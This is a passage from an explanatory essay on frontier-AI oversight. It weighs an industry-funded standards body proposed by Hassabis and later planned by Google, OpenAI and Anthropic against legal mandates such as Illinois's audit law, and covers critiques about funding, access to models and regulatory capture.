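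Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing power. He expected it to update its tests about every three months and eventually write them itself, so that companies could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown, which is an advantage over a board at one company, because that board may hesitate to delay a release if competitors will go ahead.

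The alternative might be improvised government intervention. In June an export-control order abruptly froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

Critics see industry funding as the main weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis in which credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public members than industry representatives on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The article's three contributors, two of them former AI officials in the US government, support the general idea. They want neutral funding for writing the safety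 standards and industry funding for shared testing equipment.

They also warn that an independent body can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and Hassabis's voluntary stage would do little to change this. Because "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, a company could hand over a model a few days before launch, leaving too little time for a serious test.

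Other companies objected to who would run the standards body. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competing companies, but a body designed by the leading laboratories could favour tests that suit their models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation.

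By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to launch the body themselves, now without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and still took FINRA as their model, although FINRA answers to a regulator.

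Without legal backing, the new body would be a voluntary board shared by several companies. It might still run valuable tests, and the companies could make its decisions binding by contract. But a company that disliked a result might be able to leave. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on industry-wide voluntary programmes suggest that the body could also delay legislation.

### The case against legal mandates

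Opponents of mandates argue that legislators cannot keep up with AI, and the evidence from Illinois is mixed. A senator filed the first of four amendments to the bill on 11 May 2026, and both houses had passed it by 29 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House voted for it 110 to 0. But the audits will not begin until almost 18 months after the governor signed the bill, and developers may release several generations of models before then.

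Illinois let developers write their own frameworks instead of setting technical rules that would soon be out of date, but this gives companies more control over the standard they have to meet. Hassabis's approach might work better here, because a specialist body could change its tests every few months without waiting for a legislature.

The history of medical review gives good evidence that legally required review can become box-ticking. GAO tested three review boards by giving them a file with a serious problem in it. Coast IRB corrected the wording of the consent form but missed a false claim about the device itself. The other two boards asked good questions under the same federal rules, which suggests that a mandate can ensure a review happens without making the reviewer curious. Regulators could test AI auditors in the same way.

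Outside expertise is scarce because the people who best understand advanced AI mostly work for the companies that build it. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring specialists in advanced AI safety, and many of those specialists will be former employees of the developers. The shortage could delay audits or make them superficial. Voluntary boards face the same shortage, however, and their members are often part-time. A legal requirement at least creates steady demand for auditors and gives firms a reason to train more of them.

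Companies may also persuade legislators or regulators to serve the industry's interests. Later amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, a safety group, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, according to The X Radio. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The law takes effect in January 2027, but legislators delayed the framework and audit requirements until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

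Lawmakers can consult a company about a law without being captured by it, and it is unclear who asked for the delay. Illinois still adopted an audit requirement that California and New York lack, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. A regulator can also be more willing than a company's own panel to judge an awkward question, as Britain's Information Commissioner was when she ruled on the Royal Free's use of patient records.

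The ban on private lawsuits may matter more than the consultation. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, so nobody else can enforce the law in court if that office is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large developer. Federal inspectors of medical boards also had legal powers but rarely visited.
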